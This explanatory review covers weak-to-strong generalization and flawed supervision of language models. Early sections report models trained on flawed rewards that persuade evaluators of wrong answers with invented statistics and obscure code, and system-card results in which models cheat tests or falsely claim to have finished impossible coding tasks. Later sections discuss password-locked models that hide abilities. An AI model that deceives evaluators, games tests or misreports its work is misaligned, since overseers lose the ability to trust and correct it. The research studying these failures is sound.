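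In the second task, a model wrote programs, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of the roughly 34 benchmark tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering for the programs. Participants judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, with three minutes per question and ten per program. They earned more for correct judgments, and those judging programs could run them.

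| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

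Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a different mix of problems. The evaluators did not become careless either. They spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were hard to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure let the evaluator find the bug. The program it wrote after training passed only 26.8 percent, but it passed every test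 the evaluator wrote.

These results fit a gap in the evaluators' checking. Copying human beliefs cannot explain them. Nobody had an opinion about a program that did not yet exist, and the evaluators came to believe the wrong answers because of what the model wrote. As a control, the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and the evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less, so the flawed reward caused at least part of the effect.

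### The stories were cut short

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems in this experiment's code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut each story to about 482 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the cut stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

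In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, but had stayed around 50 percent in the original. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect therefore depended on details of the setup.

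The rerun covered only the Chatbot Arena reward and did not include human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the better model's remaining wrong answers would also have been more convincing. Chandna and colleagues did not retest the programming result, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

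The original researchers defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They say they built the flaws into the reward on purpose to represent flawed supervision, and never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive. They also argue that real people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article, and that developers with less computing power often cut long inputs. Their critics answer that the paper did not mention these choices and presented the setup as standard practice.

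The criticism mostly changes how to explain the question-answering results. In most cases the model lacked the information it needed to answer, so missing knowledge accounts for many of its wrong answers. The reward could not detect these errors, so training on it taught the model to argue for them well. The two problems can combine, because persuasive wrong answers raise a model's reward most when it cannot find the right one. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll consider the risk plausible but think the reported effects are probably much too large. The programming result is better evidence, though it too needs a rerun with complete problem descriptions.

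### Tasks that nobody can complete

Impossible tasks are useful for testing models because researchers know the right response is to report that the task cannot be done. For example, a programming task may be impossible because its tests contradict its instructions. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks from two system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 percent of samples. These figures measure different behaviors, so they cannot show which model is more reliable. They are also weak evidence of how often either model does such things on ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

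The models probably did not copy a human belief here, since the developers knew the tasks were impossible. Inability explains why the models failed, but not why they didn't admit it. Cheating a test generally takes a deliberate workaround, so it points to a gap in checking. A false claim of success is more ambiguous, because a model may not have noticed that its program doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues say GPT-5.5 "lies" in these cases, but that is true only if the model knows it failed.

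Human raters may not be responsible for either behavior. Developers often train models on coding tasks with automatic tests, and a model can learn to exploit a weak test just as it can a hurried reader. Bowkis and colleagues note that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that the behavior appears to get worse as tasks get harder. This could happen without the model planning to deceive the developer during training, which is a separate risk.

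## Do labels teach a pretrained model, or only point at what it knows?

Models can pick up their raters' mistakes, but there is a case for training one on labels that the developer knows are flawed. The reasoning behind weak-to-strong generalization is that a pretrained model already has a suitable concept, such as "this reply is evasive", and the labels only point to it. Burns and colleagues rely on this view when they write that the supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". A network that starts with random parameters would have to learn the task entirely from its labels, mistakes included.

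Choosing a concept the model already has takes much less information than building a new one. Suppose a model has a million unrelated candidate concepts. Each correct yes-or-no label rules out about half of those that remain, so about 20 labels are enough to single out one.

If labels only point at what a pretrained model already knows, a handful should be enough. Larger pretrained models should also gain more from the same labels, because they have better concepts for the labels to pick out, and labels should not recover a concept the model didn't learn in pretraining. If labels mainly teach, a model should need many of them, and their accuracy should matter a great deal.

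### Prompts with random labels

The simplest way to use labels is few-shot prompting, in which a developer puts a few labeled examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether these labels have to be correct. They gave 12 models 16 examples each, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and replaced every label with a random choice from the possible answers.

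Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all models, but by almost 14 points for one model on a set of financial sentences. In a follow-up with two of the models, prompts in which every label was wrong still did better than prompts with no examples.

Other changes hurt performance more. Using random English words as labels lowered the scores of models that predict the label directly by 5 to 16 points, and replacing the example sentences with unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16. The models already associated a good review with the word "positive", and the examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

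This supports the view that labels only point at what a pretrained model knows. But random labels can't show which concept fits the examples, so the pointing came from the answer words and the format. Those are a weak way to point a model at the truth. In a safety assessment, for example, "safe" and "unsafe" could describe either whether an agent is actually safe or whether reviewers think it is.

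*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the random-label result and found a limit to it. The prompts contained eight short descriptions, each labeled "cat" or "dog". When all eight labels were "cat", six models with up to 8 billion parameters classified at most 12 percent of new dog descriptions correctly. Guessing "cat" is reasonable after eight such examples, but the models did no better when the labels were a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". They gave those words 42 to 67 percent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 percent.

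Liu also decoded the intermediate layers of one of these models in the all-"cat" case. The middle layers gave the correct answer almost every time, but the later layers overrode it. Labels can therefore point a model away from an answer it has already worked out.

### Labels that contradict what the model learned

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, follow a consistent rule, with every positive review marked negative and every negative one positive. A model that learns the rule from the labels should give reversed answers, while a model that uses the labels only to identify a concept it already knows should not.

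*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that the ability to follow flipped labels in a prompt emerges as models grow. With flipped labels, GPT-3 models dropped to the level of guessing but did not adopt the reversed rule. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) found something similar in a newer model with 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on eight tasks was 79.3 percent with correct examples and 52.8 percent with flipped ones. On two sets of film reviews, about half its answers matched the flipped labels, so it had neither kept the old rule nor learned the new one.

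Small models can sometimes learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, could do so on tasks about understanding a given context. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone did very poorly with reversed answers on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and that fine-tuning did much better.

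These results show that consistent labels can override a model's default answers, and that this is easier with fine-tuning or a larger model. They don't show that the labels taught a new concept, since a model can keep its old one and reverse the answer. Systematic errors are also consistent, so the same ability could help a model learn its supervisor's mistakes.

### Recovering an ability that researchers had hidden

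Min and colleagues had to infer that their models already had the relevant concepts, but Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models they knew had the ability being tested. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, they trained a model to do a task well when its prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked model on good answers to prompts without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

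On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the model's ability. One program cannot teach a model to program, so the demonstration must have selected an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a letter from A to D carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorize, while a worked solution carries much more.

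Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored the ability in the others, usually even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little. The training seems to have selected "answer as well as you can" for the locked subjects as a group.

Flawed demonstrations worked less well than good ones, which brought out the locked model's full hidden ability. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model as demonstrations, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well below its own hidden ability, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap.

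The researchers warn that the hidden ability may be unusually easy to find in this setup because they deliberately trained the model in it before locking it. In a small test with artificial functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward. The experiment shows that labels can point a model to an ability it already has, but not how often they do so when nobody deliberately trained the ability.

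### How many labels, and how good?

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how a developer should spend a fixed labeling budget. A good label cost one dollar, and a flawed one from a small model cost ten cents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions, first on the flawed labels and then on the good ones.

Buying only flawed labels worked best on a small budget. About 650 of them, costing 65 dollars, brought the student to around 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With about 4,100 dollars, buying only good labels worked best, and accuracy reached 87 percent. A mixture worked best at budgets in between. Flawed labels improved the model at first, but each additional one helped less, until one good label helped more than ten flawed ones.

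This model needed hundreds of labels rather than a handful, so the first prediction fails for it. This may be partly because the researchers attached a new output layer with random settings, so some of the labels were used to connect the model's concepts to its answers rather than to choose among those concepts. Also putting two labeled examples in every prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost, probably because it made the task easier to recognize.

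The results fit the second prediction better. On exam questions, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, while 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent with 10 labels. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini as an assistant, and the model kept its own output layer, so its result is not directly comparable with the others. Mallen and Belrose call the trend weak evidence.

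They also varied the quality of the prompt examples and the fine-tuning labels separately. The quality of the prompt examples hardly mattered, as Min and colleagues had found, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal. So labels in a prompt mostly point at what the model already knows, while fine-tuning also changes the model to fit the labels, including their errors.

### Making a concept easier to find

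Labels can point to a concept more easily when the concept is salient, meaning that a pretrained model readily picks it out when trained or prompted on a dataset. Burns and colleagues studied salience in three ways.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" first compares prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks. Five correctly labeled examples in a prompt did little for most models, but for the largest they worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks. This fits the prediction about size. But the examples were less useful when a weak model labeled them, which differs from the random-label result. One possible reason is that larger models follow the examples more closely.

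They then tried to raise salience without labels. Before training a reward model on people's preferences, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though they gave the strong ceiling the same extra training. Some of the replies came from people or from stronger models, so part of the gain may have come from training on better answers.

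The last test used probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. If a simple probe can predict the right answers, the model represents them in an easily accessible form. The table gives average accuracy on a set of language tasks.

| Training on the strong model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on ground truth, model otherwise unchanged | 72% |
| Model fine-tuned on weak labels, then probe trained on ground truth | 78% |
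| Model fine-tuned on ground truth | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the truth easier to read from the model's activations. So the labels both picked out a concept and changed how the model represented it. But reading out the truth this way still required a probe trained on ground truth, which nobody has for questions people can't answer.

### Concepts that pretraining did not supply

The third prediction is the hardest to test, because a concept can be missing in different ways. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems and counted whichever one mentioned the sun as better. Their label-free method did no better than guessing, because the model didn't link the sun to a poem's quality. But only that link was missing. Any language model can recognize the word "sun", so labels could presumably teach this preference quickly.

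Burns and colleagues tested a different case, in which the model had learned the concepts but had never seen their names. They pretrained an image model without labels, then trained it on labels produced by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, which suggests that pretraining had already sorted images in a way that matched the categories.

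Neither experiment involves a concept the model lacks. Min and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt may not work for such a concept, and that developers may need to fine-tune on labeled data instead. The labels would then be teaching the model the concept, and it would have no prior understanding to correct their errors. If judging whether Agent N+1 is scheming requires a concept that neither people nor the model has, flawed labels will not supply it.

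### Fifty labels or a thousand

Labels work well as pointers when the alternatives are unrelated concepts. The supervisor imitator is much harder to rule out, because it gives the same answer as the truthful reporter on every question the supervisor gets right. In EleutherAI's probabilistic description, the labels favor the imitator, but the pretrained model's prior favors the ground truth.

A toy calculation shows how fast that evidence can build up. Take the supervisor from the vault example, who gets 6 percent of labels wrong, and an imitator that predicts every label. The truthful reporter always has the right answer and allows for a 6 percent chance that the label will differ. A prediction that gave probability *p* to the label that occurred costs log₂(1/*p*) bits. The truthful reporter pays 0.09 bits when the supervisor is right and 4.06 bits when the supervisor is wrong, and the imitator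 always pays nothing. The average difference per label is:

0.94 × log₂(1/0.94) + 0.06 × log₂(1/0.06) ≈ 0.33 bits

A thousand labels therefore favor the imitator by about 327 bits, and 50 labels by about 16. Each bit doubles the odds in the imitator's favor, so even 50 labels multiply them by about 85,000. The truthful reporter wins only if the model initially favors it by more than the labels favor the imitator.

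Too few labels are also a problem, because the model has to rule out unrelated concepts. A concept that matches the labels only by chance loses one bit per label, so truth gains about 0.67 bits on it each time. After 50 labels, truth is 34 bits ahead of an unrelated concept and 16 bits behind the imitator. A developer needs enough labels for the model to identify the task, but few enough that it doesn't learn to imitate the supervisor.

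This is an idealization, and its assumptions matter:

- **Perfect imitation.** If the imitator could predict only half of the errors, its advantage would fall to about 0.13 bits per label.
- **Full use of the evidence.** The calculation treats each label as independent and training as an exact updating of probabilities.
- **Two candidates.** A real model can also end up truthful on some questions and imitative on others.
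- **A known starting preference.** Nobody has measured this number for a real model, so the calculation cannot show who wins.

Some evidence supports treating a model's behavior as a sum of this kind. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave a model up to 128 examples of a personality it would not normally adopt, such as a narcissistic one. They added the log of the model's starting odds of adopting the personality to the evidence from the examples. This sum closely matched the model's behavior, with a correlation of 0.98 on data held back from the fit. As the number of examples grew, the behavior changed slowly at first and then quite suddenly.

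They also found that evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew with the square root of that number, 1,000 labels would count as about 32 and favor the imitator by 10 bits instead of 327. However, their experiments used examples in a prompt, and evidence may accumulate differently in fine-tuning.

The calculation implies that adding flawed labels can make a model worse. Burns and colleagues saw this when they trained a strong reward model on labels from a much weaker one. The strong model's accuracy on the ground truth often rose early in training and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have improved the result, but finding the peak requires ground truth.

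In the calculation, more accurate labels help more than additional ones. Cutting the label error rate from 6 percent to 1 percent lowers the imitator's advantage to about 0.08 bits per label, so it would take four times as many labels to give the imitator the same total advantage.

### When the supervisor's verdict is the easier concept

A pretrained model's initial preference for truth may be small or absent. From human writing, it may have learned the concept "what a careful reviewer would conclude" as well as it learned "what is true". If it starts with a slight preference for the reviewer's conclusion, even perfect labels will not change that, because they would fit both concepts and the model would follow the one it already preferred.

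Canavan and colleagues show that methods can pick up a more salient concept instead of the intended one. They tested mostly label-free methods and some trained on easy labeled problems. On public statements that could be sorted by accuracy or by political leaning, most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On mathematics problems, accuracy dropped when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. The character's agreement resembles a supervisor's opinion and was unrelated to which solution was correct.

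Experiments that use a small model as the supervisor may hide this problem. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, perhaps because a large model is unlikely to have learned the errors of a particular small model. A large model is much more likely to have learned the errors people make, so Burns and colleagues expect future models to imitate human supervisors more easily than their students imitated small models. Their results may therefore be too optimistic.

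## How far do strong models surpass weak supervisors in experiments?

Small models are imperfect stand-ins for human supervisors, but researchers can check every label they give. In experiments that OpenAI published in December 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how far the strong models surpassed their supervisors. The strong models almost always did better, by a lot on language tasks but by very little on the task closest to how developers train assistants.

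### How the experiment works

The experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which share an architecture and pretraining data. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, the supervisor learned from correct answers to half of the training data and then labeled the other half for the student. The strong ceiling was the performance of another copy of the student's model, trained on correct answers.

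The researchers checked the test scores many times while developing their methods, so they set aside the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks to avoid tuning the methods to them.

They report their results as performance gap recovered (PGR). If the weak supervisor scores 70 percent, the student 78 and the ceiling model 90:

PGR = (78 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.4

This student still gets 22 percent of the questions wrong, more than twice as many as the same model trained on correct answers.

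PGR is unreliable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 70 and the ceiling is 72, a student that scores 71 has a PGR of 0.5, and one more point by chance would raise it to 1. PGR also doesn't account for how well the large model did before fine-tuning, which matters in chess.

### Results on three kinds of task

For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny and the student very large. For the largest students, PGR was often above 50 percent. It rose with the size of the supervisor and, for the same weak labels, with the size of the student. Adding a loss term that rewards confident answers raised PGR much further.

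**Chess puzzles.** The model read the moves of a game and had to find the best next one. Each supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student. PGR could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language tasks.

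In some cases, a large student trained by a much weaker supervisor solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no fine-tuning. Pretraining had included games by fairly strong players, so the large models could already find many good moves, and the weak supervisor's labels made them worse. This supports more directly the claim by Canavan and colleagues that flawed supervision can leave a model worse than its base version. PGR would not reveal the damage. For example, a model whose accuracy fell from 60 to 40 percent would still have a PGR of 0.2 if its supervisor scored 30 percent and its ceiling was 80 percent.

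In the reward modeling task, the model predicted which of two ChatGPT answers human raters had preferred. PGR was usually about 10 percent and almost never above 20, even when the weak and strong models were close in size. Burns and colleagues conclude that current RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people. They list the difference in results between the language tasks and reward modeling as an open question.

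The "ground truth" in reward modeling was the raters' choices, so a student that beat its supervisor had become better at predicting what people prefer. Because people sometimes prefer wrong answers, even a PGR of 1 on this task would not show that the student had learned to recognize good answers where raters cannot.

### Did the students copy their supervisors' mistakes?

With unlimited data, a student trained only to match weak labels should learn to reproduce them exactly, including their errors, which would give a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues looked for signs of this copying in several ways.

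The first was to track the student's accuracy during training. Accuracy generally kept rising when the two models were close in size, but rose and then fell, as described earlier, when they were far apart. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out questions, which requires no ground-truth labels, gained only about 5 of those 15 points. On reward modeling, stopping at the ideal point would have raised PGR by about 5 points.

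They also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. In the PGR example, the supervisor gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right and the student gets 78 percent. If they agreed on 88 percent, both would be wrong on 20 percent, so the student would have repeated two-thirds of its supervisor's mistakes and made new ones on only 2 percent of the questions. If the student's mistakes were independent of the supervisor's, the two would agree on only about 61 percent.

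In the actual experiments, agreement between student and supervisor was high on all three kinds of task and for models of every size, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues take this to mean that the student imitates some of the supervisor's errors. High agreement alone does not prove copying, since two models may both fail a question because it is hard. Changes during training are better evidence, because the difficulty of the questions stays the same. On several language tasks, students first learned to answer correctly where the supervisor was wrong, and later switched to the supervisor's answer.

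Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did. Earlier work on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, also found that models are surprisingly bad at reproducing each other's predictions.

### Supervisors with made-up errors

Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors to find out how much the type of error matters. In one experiment, they represented science questions as long lists of numbers taken from inside a mid-sized model. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first few numbers, while the student used all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor.

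The researchers then replaced these labels with correct answers, flipping some at random to keep the error rate the same. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random errors to the output of one of the simple classifiers, the student came close to that classifier's original accuracy, filtering out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

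A second experiment, on the language tasks, kept the number of label errors fixed but changed which questions had them. The wrong labels were on the longest questions in one version, on the shortest in another, and on questions that the strong model found easy or uncertain in others. PGR varied greatly between versions. Students learned to get long questions wrong much faster than they learned the errors of a real small model, presumably because length is easy to detect.

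A supervisor's accuracy therefore does little to predict how well its student will do. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the same point mathematically for students that learn by a linear rule. In its example, supervisors in two imaginary worlds have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in the world where it can't represent the largest part of the supervisor's error, because training filters that part out, and 6 in the world where it can.

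Human errors are probably neither random nor as easy to describe as "wrong about long questions". An experiment that used random errors would make weak-to-strong generalization look almost solved. The paper acknowledges this and calls such errors very unlike the ones that matter for supervising superhuman systems.

### Replications and unfamiliar data

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. PGR was positive on 21 of the 25 datasets, and the other four were left out because every model was almost perfect on them. Most of the group's attempts to improve on basic weak-to-strong training did not consistently help.

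EleutherAI's replication confirms that the effect does not depend on OpenAI's models, but it covers only a small part of the original range. Its student used about 256 times as much pretraining computation as its supervisor, assuming, as EleutherAI does, that this computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. OpenAI's gaps were as large as ten million times. The replication's standard training also added the confidence term to plain fine-tuning, though it found only weak evidence that the term helped at this scale. It did not test chess or reward modeling, where the original results were worse.

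In all these experiments, the supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had learned from. People who supervise a superhuman system will often have to judge cases unlike any they know. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, and trained a student on the labels. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

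They then tried shifts that occur in practice. As in OpenAI's image experiment, AlexNet supervised DINO, a much stronger model pretrained without labels. The researchers kept DINO fixed and trained only a classifier on top of it. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| What the supervisor labeled | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
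| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student recovered about 61 percent of the gap on familiar photographs, but an average of less than 2 percent on the three shifted datasets. The ceilings show that DINO could have done far better on all three.

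The effect was milder for text. When models classified product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, students still beat their supervisors, but PGR fell from 31 to 11 percent for one pair of models and from 53 to 30 percent for another. PGR hardly fell when students were tested on learning people's preferences about harmless answers from a supervisor trained on helpful ones. These comparisons probably understate the effect, because the students in the shifted tests had more training examples, three times as many in the preference test.

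The study doesn't show why unfamiliar data is so harmful. Unfamiliar images made the supervisor's labels less accurate and may also have made the errors easier for the student to learn. These effects are hard to separate because most shifts cause both. Jeon and colleagues recovered more of the gap by having several supervisors label the data and letting the student learn which to trust, but on the shifted images the student still recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

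### When the errors follow a misleading clue

A more specific kind of mismatch involves spurious correlations, where a clue usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. It will then be wrong about the few cows that stand in deserts.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, varied this minority's share of the data separately for the supervisor and the student. Their theory, for a simplified form of regression, predicts that the student always beats its supervisor if the minority share is the same for both and the student has enough labels. The gain shrinks as the shares move apart and can disappear, even with unlimited labels.

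They tested this on four image datasets with pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student gained more as the minority share in its own data rose. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, with a minority share of 5 percent or less, students gained on all four datasets if their own data was equally skewed, but the gain shrank as their data became more balanced.

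This is surprising because balanced data normally helps a model ignore a misleading background. The supervisor probably made most of its mistakes on the minority examples, so balancing the data gave the student more of those mistakes to learn from.

A developer could make the same mistake with safety assessments. Suppose reviewers have learned from past agents that a long list of reassuring studies nearly always means an agent is safe. To teach the assessor not to rely on length, the developer might ask them to label many unusual cases in which the list is long but the agent is dangerous. This would help if the labels were reliable, but if the reviewers get those cases wrong, the extra labels will teach the assessor to rely on length even more.

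### Are small models a fair substitute for people?

Burns and colleagues discuss two ways their setup could make the problem look easier than it is. First, future models will probably imitate people more easily than the students in these experiments imitated small models.

The researchers tested an extreme version of this concern. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct", and asked for the student's view, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating the verdict. Average PGR across the language tasks fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 without the sentence. With the confidence term, which had brought PGR to around 0.8 on the original tasks, the average was only 0.046, although the term still helped noticeably on several tasks.

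This test is harsher than real supervision, in which a model would have to predict a reviewer's conclusions itself. Human supervision probably falls between the two experiments, at a point that depends on how easily the model can predict its reviewers. This ability is likely to change as models improve.

The researchers also suggest having children of about eight supervise today's strongest models as a check. The children would make human mistakes, and the researchers would still know the right answers. If the results resembled those with small models, that would be some reassurance. But the models have read a great deal about the typical mistakes of schoolchildren, and perhaps less about the mistakes that experts make at the edge of their field.

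The second difference is that the models may have seen the answers before. GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly contained simple science questions like those in the tests, along with human answers, so the labels probably only had to bring out something the model had already read. A model that surpasses people may have learned its most important skills without seeing a person demonstrate them, for example through reinforcement learning. Those skills could be harder to bring out, which is another reason the results may be too optimistic.

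Burns and colleagues reply with their AlexNet experiment, since DINO had never seen a classification label. AlexNet, the weak supervisor, classified 56.6 percent of images correctly. The smaller of two DINO models trained on its labels reached 60.7 percent, with a ceiling of 63.7, and the larger reached 64.2, with a ceiling of 74.9. The two models recovered 58 and 42 percent of the gap between AlexNet and their ceilings, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model did not get from labeled examples.

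The experiment does not settle the matter, because people recognize image categories such as dog breeds and vehicles well, and a concept that people lack is probably harder to bring out. Later results suggest that the reply holds only when the supervisor is working with familiar kinds of input. When Jeon and colleagues repeated the pairing of AlexNet with the larger DINO model, it did at least as well on familiar photographs but recovered almost nothing on photographs from new places. An assessment of Agent N+1 would be closer to the case of new places, since its reviewers would have gained their experience on weaker agents.

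## When can a student provably do better than its teacher?

In OpenAI's experiments, how far a student surpassed its supervisor depended on the type of label errors as well as their number. Several groups have since tried to prove when a student will do better than its supervisor, which theoretical papers usually call the teacher. Each proof assumes conditions that stop the student from copying all the supervisor's errors. These conditions may not hold for human supervisors, whose mistakes often follow patterns that a strong model can easily predict.

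### Errors that the student cannot express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student whose internal representation of the data stays fixed. Training adjusts only a simple function on top of it, such as the last layer of a network, so the student can produce some sets of answers and not others. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of answers, and prove that:

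student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit, which is the average squared difference between their answers.

Suppose there are only two questions, each with a number as its answer, so that a pair of answers is a point in the plane. The truth is (3, 0) and the supervisor answers (2, 2). The student can give any answer to the first question but always answers 0 to the second, so it can reach only the horizontal axis. Training takes it to the point on the axis closest to the supervisor's answers, which is (2, 0). Adding up the squared differences instead of averaging them gives:

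- **Supervisor's error:** (2 − 3)² + (2 − 0)² = 5
- **Misfit:** (2 − 2)² + (0 − 2)² = 4
- **Student's error:** (2 − 3)² + (0 − 0)² = 1

The student can express the teacher's error on the first question but not the one on the second, so it copies the error of 1 and drops the error of 4. A student able to reach every point in the plane would end at (2, 2) and copy both errors.

The proof is a version of the Pythagorean theorem. The shortest line from the supervisor's answers to the axis meets it at a right angle, so the three errors are the squared lengths of the sides of a right triangle. If the set of answers the student can give has edges, the angle can be wider than a right angle, and the student's error is then lower than the supervisor's by more than the misfit.

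The theorem holds whatever errors the supervisor makes, but it places three conditions on the student. The correct answers must be among those the student can reach. The student must find the reachable answers closest to the supervisor's over all possible questions, not just a sample. And the set of reachable answers must be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

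Without convexity, the student can do worse than its supervisor. Suppose it could reach only (3, 0) and (2, 3). It would choose (2, 3), which is closer to the supervisor's answers, and have an error of 10, twice the supervisor's. If it could also reach the points on the line between them, it would choose (2.3, 2.1), with an error of 4.9. The theorem would then hold, but the student's error would be only 0.1 lower than the supervisor's.

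Charikar and colleagues also prove an approximate version for cases where labels are limited and the student can represent the true function almost but not exactly. This version adds error terms, some of which shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making them ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many labels. In their experiments on predicting molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit, but the extra terms were not always small. On one dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while the student's actual error was 1.39.

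The theorem still holds when a student model can express its supervisor's errors, but it no longer guarantees any improvement. Suppose a model that assesses safety has learned from human writing that reviewers trust a long list of reassuring studies. It can reproduce their mistaken verdicts exactly, so the misfit, and therefore the guaranteed gain, is zero. Making the student more capable can reduce the guaranteed gain if it lets the student express more of the reviewers' mistakes.

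### Disagreement can also mean that the student lost the truth

Now suppose the truth in the plane example is (3, 2), which the student cannot reach. The supervisor's answers, (2, 2), have an error of 1, while the student still lands on (2, 0), with an error of 5. The misfit is still 4. A developer who sees only the two sets of answers cannot tell whether the student dropped a mistake or a correct answer.

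Charikar and colleagues saw this when they had the better model supervise the worse one. The misfit then roughly matched how much accuracy the student lost. They also found that when pretraining data was scarce, the smaller model learned the better representation, so size alone does not show which model should supervise.

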